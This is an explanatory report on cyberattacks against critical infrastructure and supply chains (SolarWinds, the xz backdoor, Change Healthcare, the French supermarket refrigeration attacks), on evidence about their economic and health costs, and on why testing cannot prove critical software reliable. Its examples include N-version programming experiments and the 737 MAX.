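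Customers had few means of spotting either attack. The compromised SolarWinds updates had valid digital signatures because they did come from SolarWinds. A staged rollout, the likely remedy for CrowdStrike's faulty file, offers less protection against such attacks, because an attacker can make malicious code wait until the rollout is over. The code in Orion stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation. Installing updates quickly and installing them slowly both carry risks. NotPetya reached some companies because they had promptly installed an update to a tax program, and it spread inside them partly because they had been slow to install a Windows update.

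### A component with one maintainer: xz

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz, a free file-compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone had hidden a backdoor in it that would have let the holder of a particular digital key run commands on affected machines.

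For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained xz in his spare time. From 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to whoever was behind Jia Tan, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. He eventually gave Jia Tan the right to publish new versions, which Jia Tan used to add the backdoor in February 2024.

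The attackers intended to get in through OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, rather than through xz itself. OpenSSH does not need xz, but several Linux distributions had modified it to load another library, which in turn loaded xz. The attackers had followed this chain of dependencies from one of the most closely watched programs in the world to one that a single tired volunteer maintained.

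Freund found the backdoor before it reached the stable versions of Linux that most servers run, so it seems to have done little direct harm. It is reassuring that anyone could inspect the code and somebody did, but the discovery depended on a half-second delay that a more careful attacker might have avoided. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. More than two years of patient work suggests a state but doesn't prove it.

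### A company in the middle: Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. Few patients had heard of it before February 2024, but it handled about 15 billion transactions a year and touched roughly one in three American patient records.

On 12 February, criminals used a stolen password to enter a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity, as UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress. Nine days later they encrypted Change Healthcare's systems. UnitedHealth disconnected Change from its customers to keep the attack from spreading. For weeks, many pharmacies could not check patients' insurance and many hospitals could not get paid. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 74% reported direct effects on patient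 care. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but recovery was still slow.

The hospitals' own computers worked throughout. Running different software at each hospital would not have helped much, because the hospitals shared a supplier and could not quickly switch to another. Geer and colleagues expected countries to guard unique targets like Change, but a country has to recognize such a target before it can guard it.

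Airports had a similar but smaller disruption in September 2025, when ransomware disabled Collins Aerospace check-in software that many airlines share. Staff at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin had to check in passengers by hand, and Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. Passengers could still fly, with delays, because staff could replace some of the software's functions with laptops and handwritten boarding passes.

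### Controllers that nobody patches

Some machines stay in service long after people stop maintaining their software. A shop may keep a refrigeration unit until the machinery wears out, and a contractor may connect it to the internet to adjust the temperature remotely.

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites in France, most of them supermarkets. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), the official French account, says they changed the defrost settings to high temperatures, which ruined large amounts of food and started at least 15 fires. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). The attackers also disabled automatic alerts, Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh*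 (2026) reports, and few people were around at that hour to notice.

The attackers seem to have broken in easily. TechRadar's *Trust us when we say it was 'spoiled'* (2026) reports that, according to Danfoss, which made the controllers, many of the supermarkets had obsolete devices or outdated built-in software (firmware). The attack reached about 7% of French supermarkets, so customers could shop elsewhere and the country did not run short of food. In early November, a second wave hit more than 100 establishments across Europe. It also affected refrigerators at French blood banks, and staff had to move some of the blood, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.

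France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. CERT-FR gives four reasons:

- The attackers' servers had also scanned equipment used in small energy and water plants, with techniques that the unit is known to use.
- The attackers found their targets with a scanning tool that the unit normally uses.
- The unit's propaganda outlet publicised the attack the next day.
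- Investigators found traces of Farsi on the servers.

The shared servers are the strongest of this evidence, because other groups can use the same scanning tool and anyone can leave a few words of Farsi behind. Xinhua's *L'Iran rejette les accusations françaises d'implication dans une cyberattaque* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry called the accusation malicious and baseless. Boursorama's *Cyberattaque contre des frigos* (2026) reports that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, declined to say whether Iran was also behind the attack on the blood service's refrigeration contractor, because the investigation was still open.

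The American case is much less certain. In August 2026, freezers failed overnight in the shops of at least six US military bases. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *French officials suspect Iran is behind refrigerator hacks, sources say* that Pentagon investigators are treating the failures as a suspected cyberattack, with Iran as a suspect, but Reuters could not establish a link with the attacks in France. The Defense Department has confirmed a joint investigation, but it had not officially concluded that the failures were a cyberattack when Montana Public Radio published *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* on 9 November 2026.

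Water systems have similar weaknesses. In November 2023 a group that France identifies as a front for Shahid Kaveh broke into controllers at American water facilities, many of which still used the manufacturer's default password. In July 2026 an attack hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota, and US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was likely responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

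### Access kept for later

A state that wants to stop a service during a crisis may need to break in long before the crisis starts, and there is good evidence that some states have done this. In December 2015 attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours, after spending months inside the electricity companies' networks. Ten years later attackers made coordinated attempts to damage Poland's electricity infrastructure, though Poland seems to have avoided the most serious damage. *Panorama de la cybermenace 2025*, the annual review by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes this as the first such case in an EU country.

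Preparation also preceded the French refrigeration attack. CERT-FR reports that Shahid Kaveh was scanning industrial control systems in France in April 2026, six months earlier. However, scanning only identifies systems that can be reached, which is far from gaining access to them. Leaked documents from 2020 show that the unit had studied how to damage ships, petrol stations and satellite communications, but Outlook India notes that the documents do not establish that the unit carried out all these plans.

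In February 2024, American agencies reported that the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies assessed with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a conflict, but China denies the allegations.

The agencies' investigators found the intrusions but had to infer their purpose. They argued mainly that a small water company holds few secrets worth five years of effort, and that the intruders behaved unlike ordinary spies. That is reasonable, though spying and sabotage begin in much the same way, as the SolarWinds attack showed. It is harder to say whether the attackers could still use their access when ordered to. Operators replace equipment and change passwords, often without knowing that they are locking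 anyone out, and attackers cannot fully test a blackout without causing one. Investigators also cannot tell from the known intrusions how many others exist.

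## How much damage has been done, and how bad could it get?

Most published estimates of what software failures cost come from models that insurers and consultants build within days, using assumptions about who lost what. Two teams of researchers took longer and compared organisations that an attack had harmed with similar ones it had missed. Their results are the closest thing to a measurement of harm. Warnings of much worse events are based on hypothetical scenarios.

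### What NotPetya cost other companies

NotPetya, the Russian cyberattack of 2017, entered companies through Ukrainian tax software. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight large listed companies that it hit, including Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck. The eight companies disclosed losses totaling $1.8 billion. The paper also identifies 233 of their customers and 320 of their suppliers from a database of trading relationships.

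A customer's profits might have fallen that year for unrelated reasons, so the researchers compared each customer with firms of similar size in the same country and industry that did not buy from the eight. The profits of the two groups had moved together before 2017. The researchers give the example of two American makers of medical equipment, one that ships with Maersk and one with Evergreen. Only Maersk had a Ukrainian subsidiary, which has nothing to do with how well either customer was run.

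After the attack, the customers' yearly operating profit fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison firms, which is about a quarter of what a typical firm in the sample earns. The 95% range runs from about 0.1% to 2.5%, so the attack probably hurt customers, but by how much is uncertain. Among customers with no more than four suppliers in the relevant industry, profit fell by 2.9% of assets, while those with five or more had no detectable loss. The suppliers of the eight companies showed no clear loss either.

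The study also puts the customers' loss at $7.3 billion, four times the direct damage, and Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) kept that ratio in the published version. This estimate is much weaker evidence than the comparison behind it. Judging by the averages in the study, the $7.3 billion is based on customers losing 1.3% of their profits, but the comparison found a loss of 1.3% of their assets, a far larger amount. Taken literally, that result would come to over $100 billion a year, which isn't believable for firms that lost one supplier for a few weeks. The comparison counts every firm equally, so it probably reveals little about the largest firms, which hold most of the assets. The news service MLex, apparently working from an earlier draft, had reported a loss of $15 billion.

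### Deaths in attacked hospitals

In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2026), Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay studied ransomware in American hospitals. They compiled a list of attacks from breach reports, news coverage and a monitoring company's records, and matched it to claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. The data include 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

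An attacked hospital often turns ambulances away, which changes the mix of patients it admits. The researchers therefore looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. These patients are sicker than average because they had not yet gone home, so the researchers measured the same difference at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted it. They used two comparison groups: similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state, and hospitals attacked at least five weeks later.

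| Comparison group | Extra deaths per 100 patients | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals in the same state | 1.27 | 0.4 to 2.1 |
| Hospitals attacked later | 1.40 | 0.5 to 2.3 |
| Similar hospitals, without the two largest attacks | 1.15 | 0.0 to 2.3 |
| Hospitals attacked later, without the two largest attacks | 1.26 | 0.1 to 2.4 |

About 3.7 of every 100 patients in the data died in hospital, so the main results amount to a rise of 34% to 38%. Excluding the largest attacks barely changes the estimate but makes it less certain, as the last two rows show. In an earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found a smaller increase against the first comparison group, 0.77 deaths per 100 patients, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

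The draft found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died may therefore have been close to death already, although the data aren't enough to establish this. The draft found larger effects in the 31 attacks that visibly disrupted care, as one would expect if the disruption caused the deaths. Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the diverted patients, and Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths there. Patient numbers at the attacked hospitals recovered within about three weeks.

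The security company Paubox cites an estimate, from an earlier version of the study, that the attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients in six years, or roughly seven to eleven a year. The estimate leaves out patients with other insurance and those who died because an ambulance had to drive further.

### Estimates made in a hurry

Five days after CrowdStrike's faulty update, the insurer Parametrix estimated that it would cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Parametrix thought the worldwide total might be $15 billion, according to Semafor's *CrowdStrike’s IT outage costs companies over $5B* (2024). TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions* reports that the update affected about a quarter of the Fortune 500, and that banks and healthcare companies bore around $3 billion of the loss.

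Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, estimated that the Microsoft outage of November 2026 cost about $7 billion, a figure its head, Patrick Anderson, called a starting point. Around 430 million people use Microsoft 365, but most of them were only inconvenienced. Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft* reports that Anderson assumed that up to 26 million users on the Thursday and 51 million on the Friday lost enough work to matter. That makes 77 million lost or damaged working days, at an average of about $91 each. Nobody counted those users, and if there were half as many, the cost would also be halved.

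The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that rates cyber incidents, estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) would cost the United Kingdom £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Production had stopped for several weeks, and most of the cost was lost output at JLR and its suppliers. The Centre published the estimate in October, before the factories were fully running again, and the figure depended heavily on when they would be.

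| Event | Estimate | Whose losses it covers | What could change it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $5.4 billion | Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft | Adding smaller and foreign firms |
| Jaguar Land Rover, August 2025 | £1.9 billion | Organisations in the UK | The date of full recovery |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | About $7 billion | Users and employers worldwide | The number of users who really lost work |

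These totals are hard to compare because each covers a different set of victims. JLR lost about $350 million, while the attack cost the British economy about $2.5 billion, according to iPress.ua's *Кібератака російських хакерів на Jaguar Land Rover завдала збитків на $2,5 млрд*, which relays The New York Times. Microsoft expects its outage to cost it $200 million to $500 million in revenue, plus credits to customers, as Zoller and Stephan (2026) report in *Microsoft-Aktie versucht sich an leichter Erholung*. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS expected insurers to pay $300 million to $500 million for the Microsoft outage. madata.gr's *Τσουχτερός ο λογαριασμός για τη Microsoft μετά το ψηφιακό «έμφραγμα»* explains that most policies cover attacks but not technical faults, so insured losses can understate the total damage.

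Early estimates can also count delayed sales as lost ones. NotPetya pushed €35 million of sales at the skincare company Beiersdorf from one quarter into the next, and an estimate made in the earlier quarter would have counted them all as lost. A factory that stops for five weeks and then works 10% above its normal rate for 25 weeks recovers half of its lost output. Much office work is also delayed rather than lost, since people who can't open their emails on Friday answer them on Monday.

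Other omissions make the totals too low. IBTimes Australia reported that British hospitals cancelled operations and had trouble with urgent cancer referrals during the Microsoft outage. Estimates of lost productivity leave out the harm to patients who wait longer for a diagnosis, as well as the deaths in the hospital study, because neither produces a bill.

Even a company's own accounts may not show how much an attack cost it. JLR's revenue fell by 21% in the year of the attack, but Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover profit slumps after cyber attack* (2026) notes that American tariffs, tougher competition in China and the end of some older models also hurt the company. Separating out the attack's share would require a comparison group like the one the NotPetya researchers built, and few carmakers are like JLR.

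### Worst cases on paper

*When digital systems fail*, a report from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), calls a "digital pandemic" plausible, meaning an escalating failure of critical digital systems on a large scale. It concentrates on causes that involve no attacker, including natural hazards and failures that spread from one system to the next. The report draws on the judgement of senior practitioners from governments, companies, universities and international bodies, so it is decent evidence about which dependencies worry the people who run such systems, but weak evidence about how likely a collapse is.

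Insurers estimate the cost of possible disasters because they need to know how much they might owe. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical attack on power companies in the north-eastern United States. Attackers use malicious software planted in the companies' control rooms to damage 50 generators, and 93 million people lose power. Some get it back within a day, while others wait for weeks. The estimated cost to the American economy is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version.

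The cost depends mainly on the assumption that the attackers physically damage so many generators at once, because replacing a generator takes far longer than restarting a computer. The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 lasted only hours and destroyed no generators. Lloyd's described its scenario as improbable but technologically possible. In 2023 it published another, in which an attack disables a major payments system and costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years, less than 1% of world output over that period. That figure is an average over three versions that range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, so the estimate depends heavily on the modellers' choices.

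### The case against alarm

Nothing on that scale has ever happened. Tom Johansmeyer, an insurance analyst, counts more than twenty cyber catastrophes since 1998, with a combined cost of roughly $300 billion, adjusted for inflation. Hurricane Katrina alone cost about $200 billion in today's money. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports Anderson's finding that November 2026 was the second-costliest month of the century for disruptions of this kind. The headline can be true even though the largest natural disasters cost far more. Katrina cost nearly thirty times Anderson's estimate for the Microsoft outage.

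The difference makes sense because a hurricane destroys houses and roads that take years to rebuild, while most software failures leave the buildings, the machines and usually the data intact. Microsoft's outage lasted a day, and some companies took about a week to recover from CrowdStrike's.

The losses also seem to fade as they spread. Crosignani and colleagues looked for damage among the customers of NotPetya's indirect victims and found none. The indirect victims borrowed more from their banks and found new suppliers, and they did not cut jobs or investment. These findings are evidence against the idea that one failure can bring down an economy through its supply chains.

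The forecasters' record is poor as well. Winn Schwartau, a security writer, warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and the defence secretary Leon Panetta made the same comparison in 2012. Perrow's forecast of a mass-casualty software failure did not come true within the period he gave either. Many people expected widespread failures on 1 January 2000, when older programs would misread the year, but little went wrong. This may be because companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, but countries that had done much less also had few problems.

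In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), the communication scholar Sean Lawson compared such warnings with research on real disasters and blackouts, in which people seldom panic and usually help each other. He concluded that the scenarios underestimate how well societies adapt. Some of those who issue warnings also sell protection or insurance. People are also easily alarmed during an outage. In Cuthbertson's *Microsoft outage is ‘one of the most economically damaging in history’*, a financial adviser says that when Microsoft fails, huge parts of the world economy "effectively grind to a halt". But Anderson estimates that about seven in eight users of the service lost no significant amount of work, even on the worse of the two days.

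### Why the record may mislead

The sceptics are right about the past, but 25 or 30 years is a short record when rare events account for most of the loss. Suppose that software failures cost the world $10 billion in most years, but each year has a 1% chance of a disaster that brings the cost to $3.5 trillion. The long-run average is then about $45 billion a year. There is also a 78% chance that a 25-year period includes no disaster, and people who judged by such a period would put the average at $10 billion, less than a quarter of the true figure.

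A weakness of this argument is that it works with any assumed number. If the bad year comes once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100, the average drops to about $13.5 billion, and 25 years of data is hardly enough to tell the two cases apart. The short record is a reason to distrust confident reassurance, but it doesn't support any particular forecast.

Some events recorded as modest losses were near misses that would have been larger with somewhat worse luck. Maersk could restore its network after NotPetya because a power cut had taken its Ghana office offline when the attack struck, so a clean copy survived there, as MLex recounts. Freund caught the xz backdoor largely by luck. But a full count of near misses would also have to include the cases where bad luck turned a small fault into a large loss, as it did at Microsoft.

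By some measures, dependence is growing too. Lawfare's *New Data Quantifies Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Providers*, by the team behind the hospital study, reports that attacks on American healthcare providers more than doubled between 2016 and 2021. The share that hit several facilities at once rose from 18% to 70%. The second increase matters more for the worst case, because in both the NotPetya and hospital studies, a few organisations failed while those around them kept working. NotPetya's indirect victims could turn to other suppliers and to banks willing to lend, and patients from attacked hospitals went to nearby ones.

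The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare removed part of that cushion, because so many hospitals used the company to get paid. Among hospitals that took emergency funding, Medicare revenue fell by an average of 66% in the first six weeks, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. For most of them, the relief money was larger than the loss. The government's own payment systems were still running, so it could provide help that neighbouring hospitals could not.

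## Why can testing not show that critical software is safe enough?

Before switching on critical software, an airline or a hospital would like evidence that failures will be rare enough. Engineers can usually provide such evidence for a bridge or an engine part. They estimate the heaviest load a bridge will carry and build it to hold several times as much. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes in a test will also hold 39. Metal weakens gradually, at rates engineers have measured on many similar parts, so they can replace a part before it breaks.

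A software fault is present in every copy from the first day, rather than developing through wear, and a tiny change of input can turn success into failure. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program whose counter can go no higher than 65,535, so it works that many times and fails the next, much as Intrado's emergency-call program did. Engineers cannot simply add a margin of safety, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A margin protects against a stress that engineers can measure and exceed, such as weight or heat, but most software failures come from an unusual combination of events. Heavy traffic is the closest software equivalent to such a stress, and its effects are hard to predict. In Microsoft's outage of November 2026, for example, the most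 powerful servers were the most likely to freeze.

The remaining option is to run the program for a long time and count the failures. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) argues that the time of the next failure is uncertain because nobody knows when the circumstances that cause it will recur. This is a reply to engineers who object to treating software failures as chance events, since a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever those exact circumstances recur. The reply seems right, and it means that software can have a failure rate, but a very low rate is difficult to measure.

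### How long the test has to be

For the most critical equipment on airliners, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. A target this strict is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about one chance in ten of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To rule out that rate with confidence C, a tester must keep going until a program that bad would have had only a 1 − C chance of lasting so long. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C gives the length of the test:

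t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

To show with 95% confidence that a program meets a target for average time between failures, testers must run it for about three times that long without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Test on one copy | Test on 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 4 months | 3 hours |
| One in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 12 days |
| One in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
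| One in a billion hours | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A test that could reliably tell such a program from one ten times as likely to fail would take 342 years, even with 10,000 copies.

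Running many copies also has a weakness that the table does not show. Daniels and Tudor point out that a tester who runs a million copies for an hour each learns little about what happens in the second hour. Intrado's counter would have passed any number of short tests that began at zero, and a program that mishandles 29 February can run correctly for almost four years.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, which weakens the argument that testing would take too long. Ten thousand computers, each simulating flight a hundred times faster than real time, would cover three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They argued that other doubts then limit how much confidence the tests can give. The simulated flights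 have to resemble real ones, and something has to judge billions of answers correctly. Microsoft's load tests missed its gateway defect partly because the test traffic differed from real traffic.

### Why fixing faults doesn't shorten the wait

Programmers usually fix the faults that testers find, so a program improves during testing, but more and more slowly. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Edward Adams found at IBM that about a third of the faults in some large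 systems would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from such improvement. In an earlier experiment, six stages of repair had cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

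A repair can also add a new fault, and the program's earlier record puts no limit on how bad that fault might be. For safety-critical systems, Littlewood cautiously advises treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the hours since the last repair. A team that follows this advice has to restart the count each time it finds and repairs a fault.

### Even odds

Even a long record without failures supports only a modest prediction. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should expect who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it lasts another t hours is

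t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Before the observer could give it a 50% chance of running another billion hours, it would have to run for a billion hours without failing.

The result depends on how one represents having no opinion of the program before testing, and the paper concedes that its choice is debatable. An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can predict a longer run without failure, but a short test adds little to that trust. Someone who wants even odds that the program will run for a million hours without failing, and is willing to test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

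A developer's good record is one possible reason for such a belief. By a similar calculation, if a team has built ten systems and all ten met their target, the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. This assumes the new project is like the old ones, which is hard to establish for software.

### Can several versions check each other?

A spare copy of a program contains the same faults as the original. In N-version programming, several teams instead each write their own program for the same job, and the system runs them all and uses the result that most of them give.

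If the versions failed independently, majority voting would solve the testing problem. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions that each fail once in a million runs. The majority is wrong only if at least two versions fail on the same run, which would happen about 3 times in a trillion runs if failures were independent. Testers could confirm each version's failure rate by testing, then calculate the much lower rate for the majority.

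John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students each write a program for the same imaginary missile-defence system. The program had to read radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

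The programs were reliable on their own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. All the shared failures that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

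Voting among three versions still reduced failures, but by far less than if the versions had failed independently. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 700 per million inputs for a single version and 40 per million for three versions voting. With independent failures, the rate would have been about 1 per million. Les Hatton, who analysed the same data in 1997, estimated a smaller improvement, by a factor of five to nine.

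### Hard inputs are hard for everyone

Versions can fail together even if their authors share no teachers, textbooks or habits. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why in 1985. They gave each input x a difficulty, θ(x), which is the chance that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on it. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with a chance of θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

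P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the value expected under independence. The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a random half of those and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If the versions failed independently, two of them would fail together on 0.5% of 0.5%, or 0.0025%, of inputs. They actually fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs, or a hundred times as many. This is because any input that makes one version fail must be a hard one, so the chance that the other fails too is 50% instead of 0.5%.

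Having two teams use different methods may help, because the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that programs written this way could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. But someone would have to show that a particular pair of programs had this property.

Butler and Finelli explain why that is so difficult. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Testers who ran them for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure and might well conclude that the versions were independent. An experiment can show that unreliable programs fail together, as Knight and Leveson's did, but showing that very reliable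 ones don't would take as long as the original test.

### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, attacked the experiment for years, as did several of his former students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson (1990) quoted and answered their objections.

The critics said that students working casually had produced poor programs, and that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed much less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. The 200 tests served only to screen out unsuitable programs, and the students had already done their own testing. A program by a participant with more than ten years of professional experience still failed on the same inputs as one by a student with none.

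Another complaint was that the task was too small to allow different designs. Its specification was six pages long, while a later UCLA experiment used one of 64 pages. Knight and Leveson answered that both tasks were tiny by industrial standards, and that the longer specification left programmers less freedom because it specified which algorithms to use.

Avizienis also said that his group at UCLA had found hardly any identical faults. But different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the group had not published a test of whether the failures were independent. A NASA team led by Eckhardt ran such a test on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and reported the work in *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*. The team included John Kelly, one of the critics, and according to Knight and Leveson, it also rejected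 the hypothesis that failures were independent.

The NASA result is the best evidence against the claim that better methods would have eliminated the problem. The criticism about students is stronger, because all these experiments used them, and all the programs were small. The exact excess of shared failures, about tenfold in the 1986 experiment, is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with professional teams writing large systems. Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures were not independent for their problem and that designers of critical systems should not assume independence.

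One dispute was about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, another of the critics, argued that if two versions give different wrong answers, the system detects the disagreement and acts on neither. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Which of them is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg ran on two programs and turned red if their outputs differed, but an aircraft's main flight controls have no safe way to stop during flight.

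Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting again with many programs written from one specification. Language models have removed the old objection that extra versions cost too much, but the variance in the Eckhardt–Lee formula remains.

### When the software does what it was told

Every version in these experiments followed the same specification. If the specification is wrong, all the versions can give the same dangerous answer and pass every test based on that specification. Nearly all the serious faults that Rushby reported in two spacecraft were errors in the specification.

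The best-known case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false reading soon after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people. Daniels and Tudor stress that the software met its requirements. Those requirements called for the nose to go down when the reading was high, but did not adequately provide for a false reading.

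A tester who checked MCAS against its requirements would have marked its behaviour on both flights as correct. Three teams working from those requirements would probably all have written software that pushed the nose down.

A test of the whole aircraft, with a pilot and a broken sensor, might have revealed the danger. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had studied how pilots would react to an unexpected nose-down movement, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly, but in the accidents the false reading also set off several other alerts, which divided the pilots' attention.

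Earlier accidents had a similar pattern. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway after its braking devices deployed late. The software, as required, was waiting for weight on both main wheels, a rule meant to keep the devices from opening in flight. In São Paulo in 2007, another A320 overran the runway after the pilot put only one of the two thrust levers into reverse, because the reverser on the other engine was out of order. The requirements allowed reverse thrust only if both levers were in reverse or idle. Each rule was sensible for the situations imagined by the people who wrote it. Daniels and Tudor count these rules as contributing factors, not sole causes.

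Requirements can also become wrong when the surroundings change. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused software from Ariane 4. The software's long record of success on Ariane 4 was poor evidence that it would work on the new rocket. Ariane 5 flew a different path, which produced a number too large for the software to handle, and the rocket was lost within a minute of launch.

### What testing can show

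Most software doesn't need to meet an aviation target. An online shop that can tolerate one failure in 1,000 hours can test for that in four months on one machine, or in less than three days on fifty.

Testing can also support fairly strong claims about safety systems that act only when something else goes wrong. Such a system needs a low probability of failure each time it has to act, which engineers call the probability of failure on demand. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) calculate in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure give 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Reaching the same confidence for less than one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 simulated emergencies.

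Software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was supposed to shut the reactor down safely in an emergency, failing no more than once in 10,000 demands. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The plant also had a much simpler backup built from hard-wired circuits, so engineers reassessed the safety of the whole station and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable. Regulators accepted that figure and licensed the reactor, and extensive testing afterwards supported it. The engineers had solved the problem largely by lowering the reliability they required of the software. British nuclear guidelines set a general limit, under which nobody could assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

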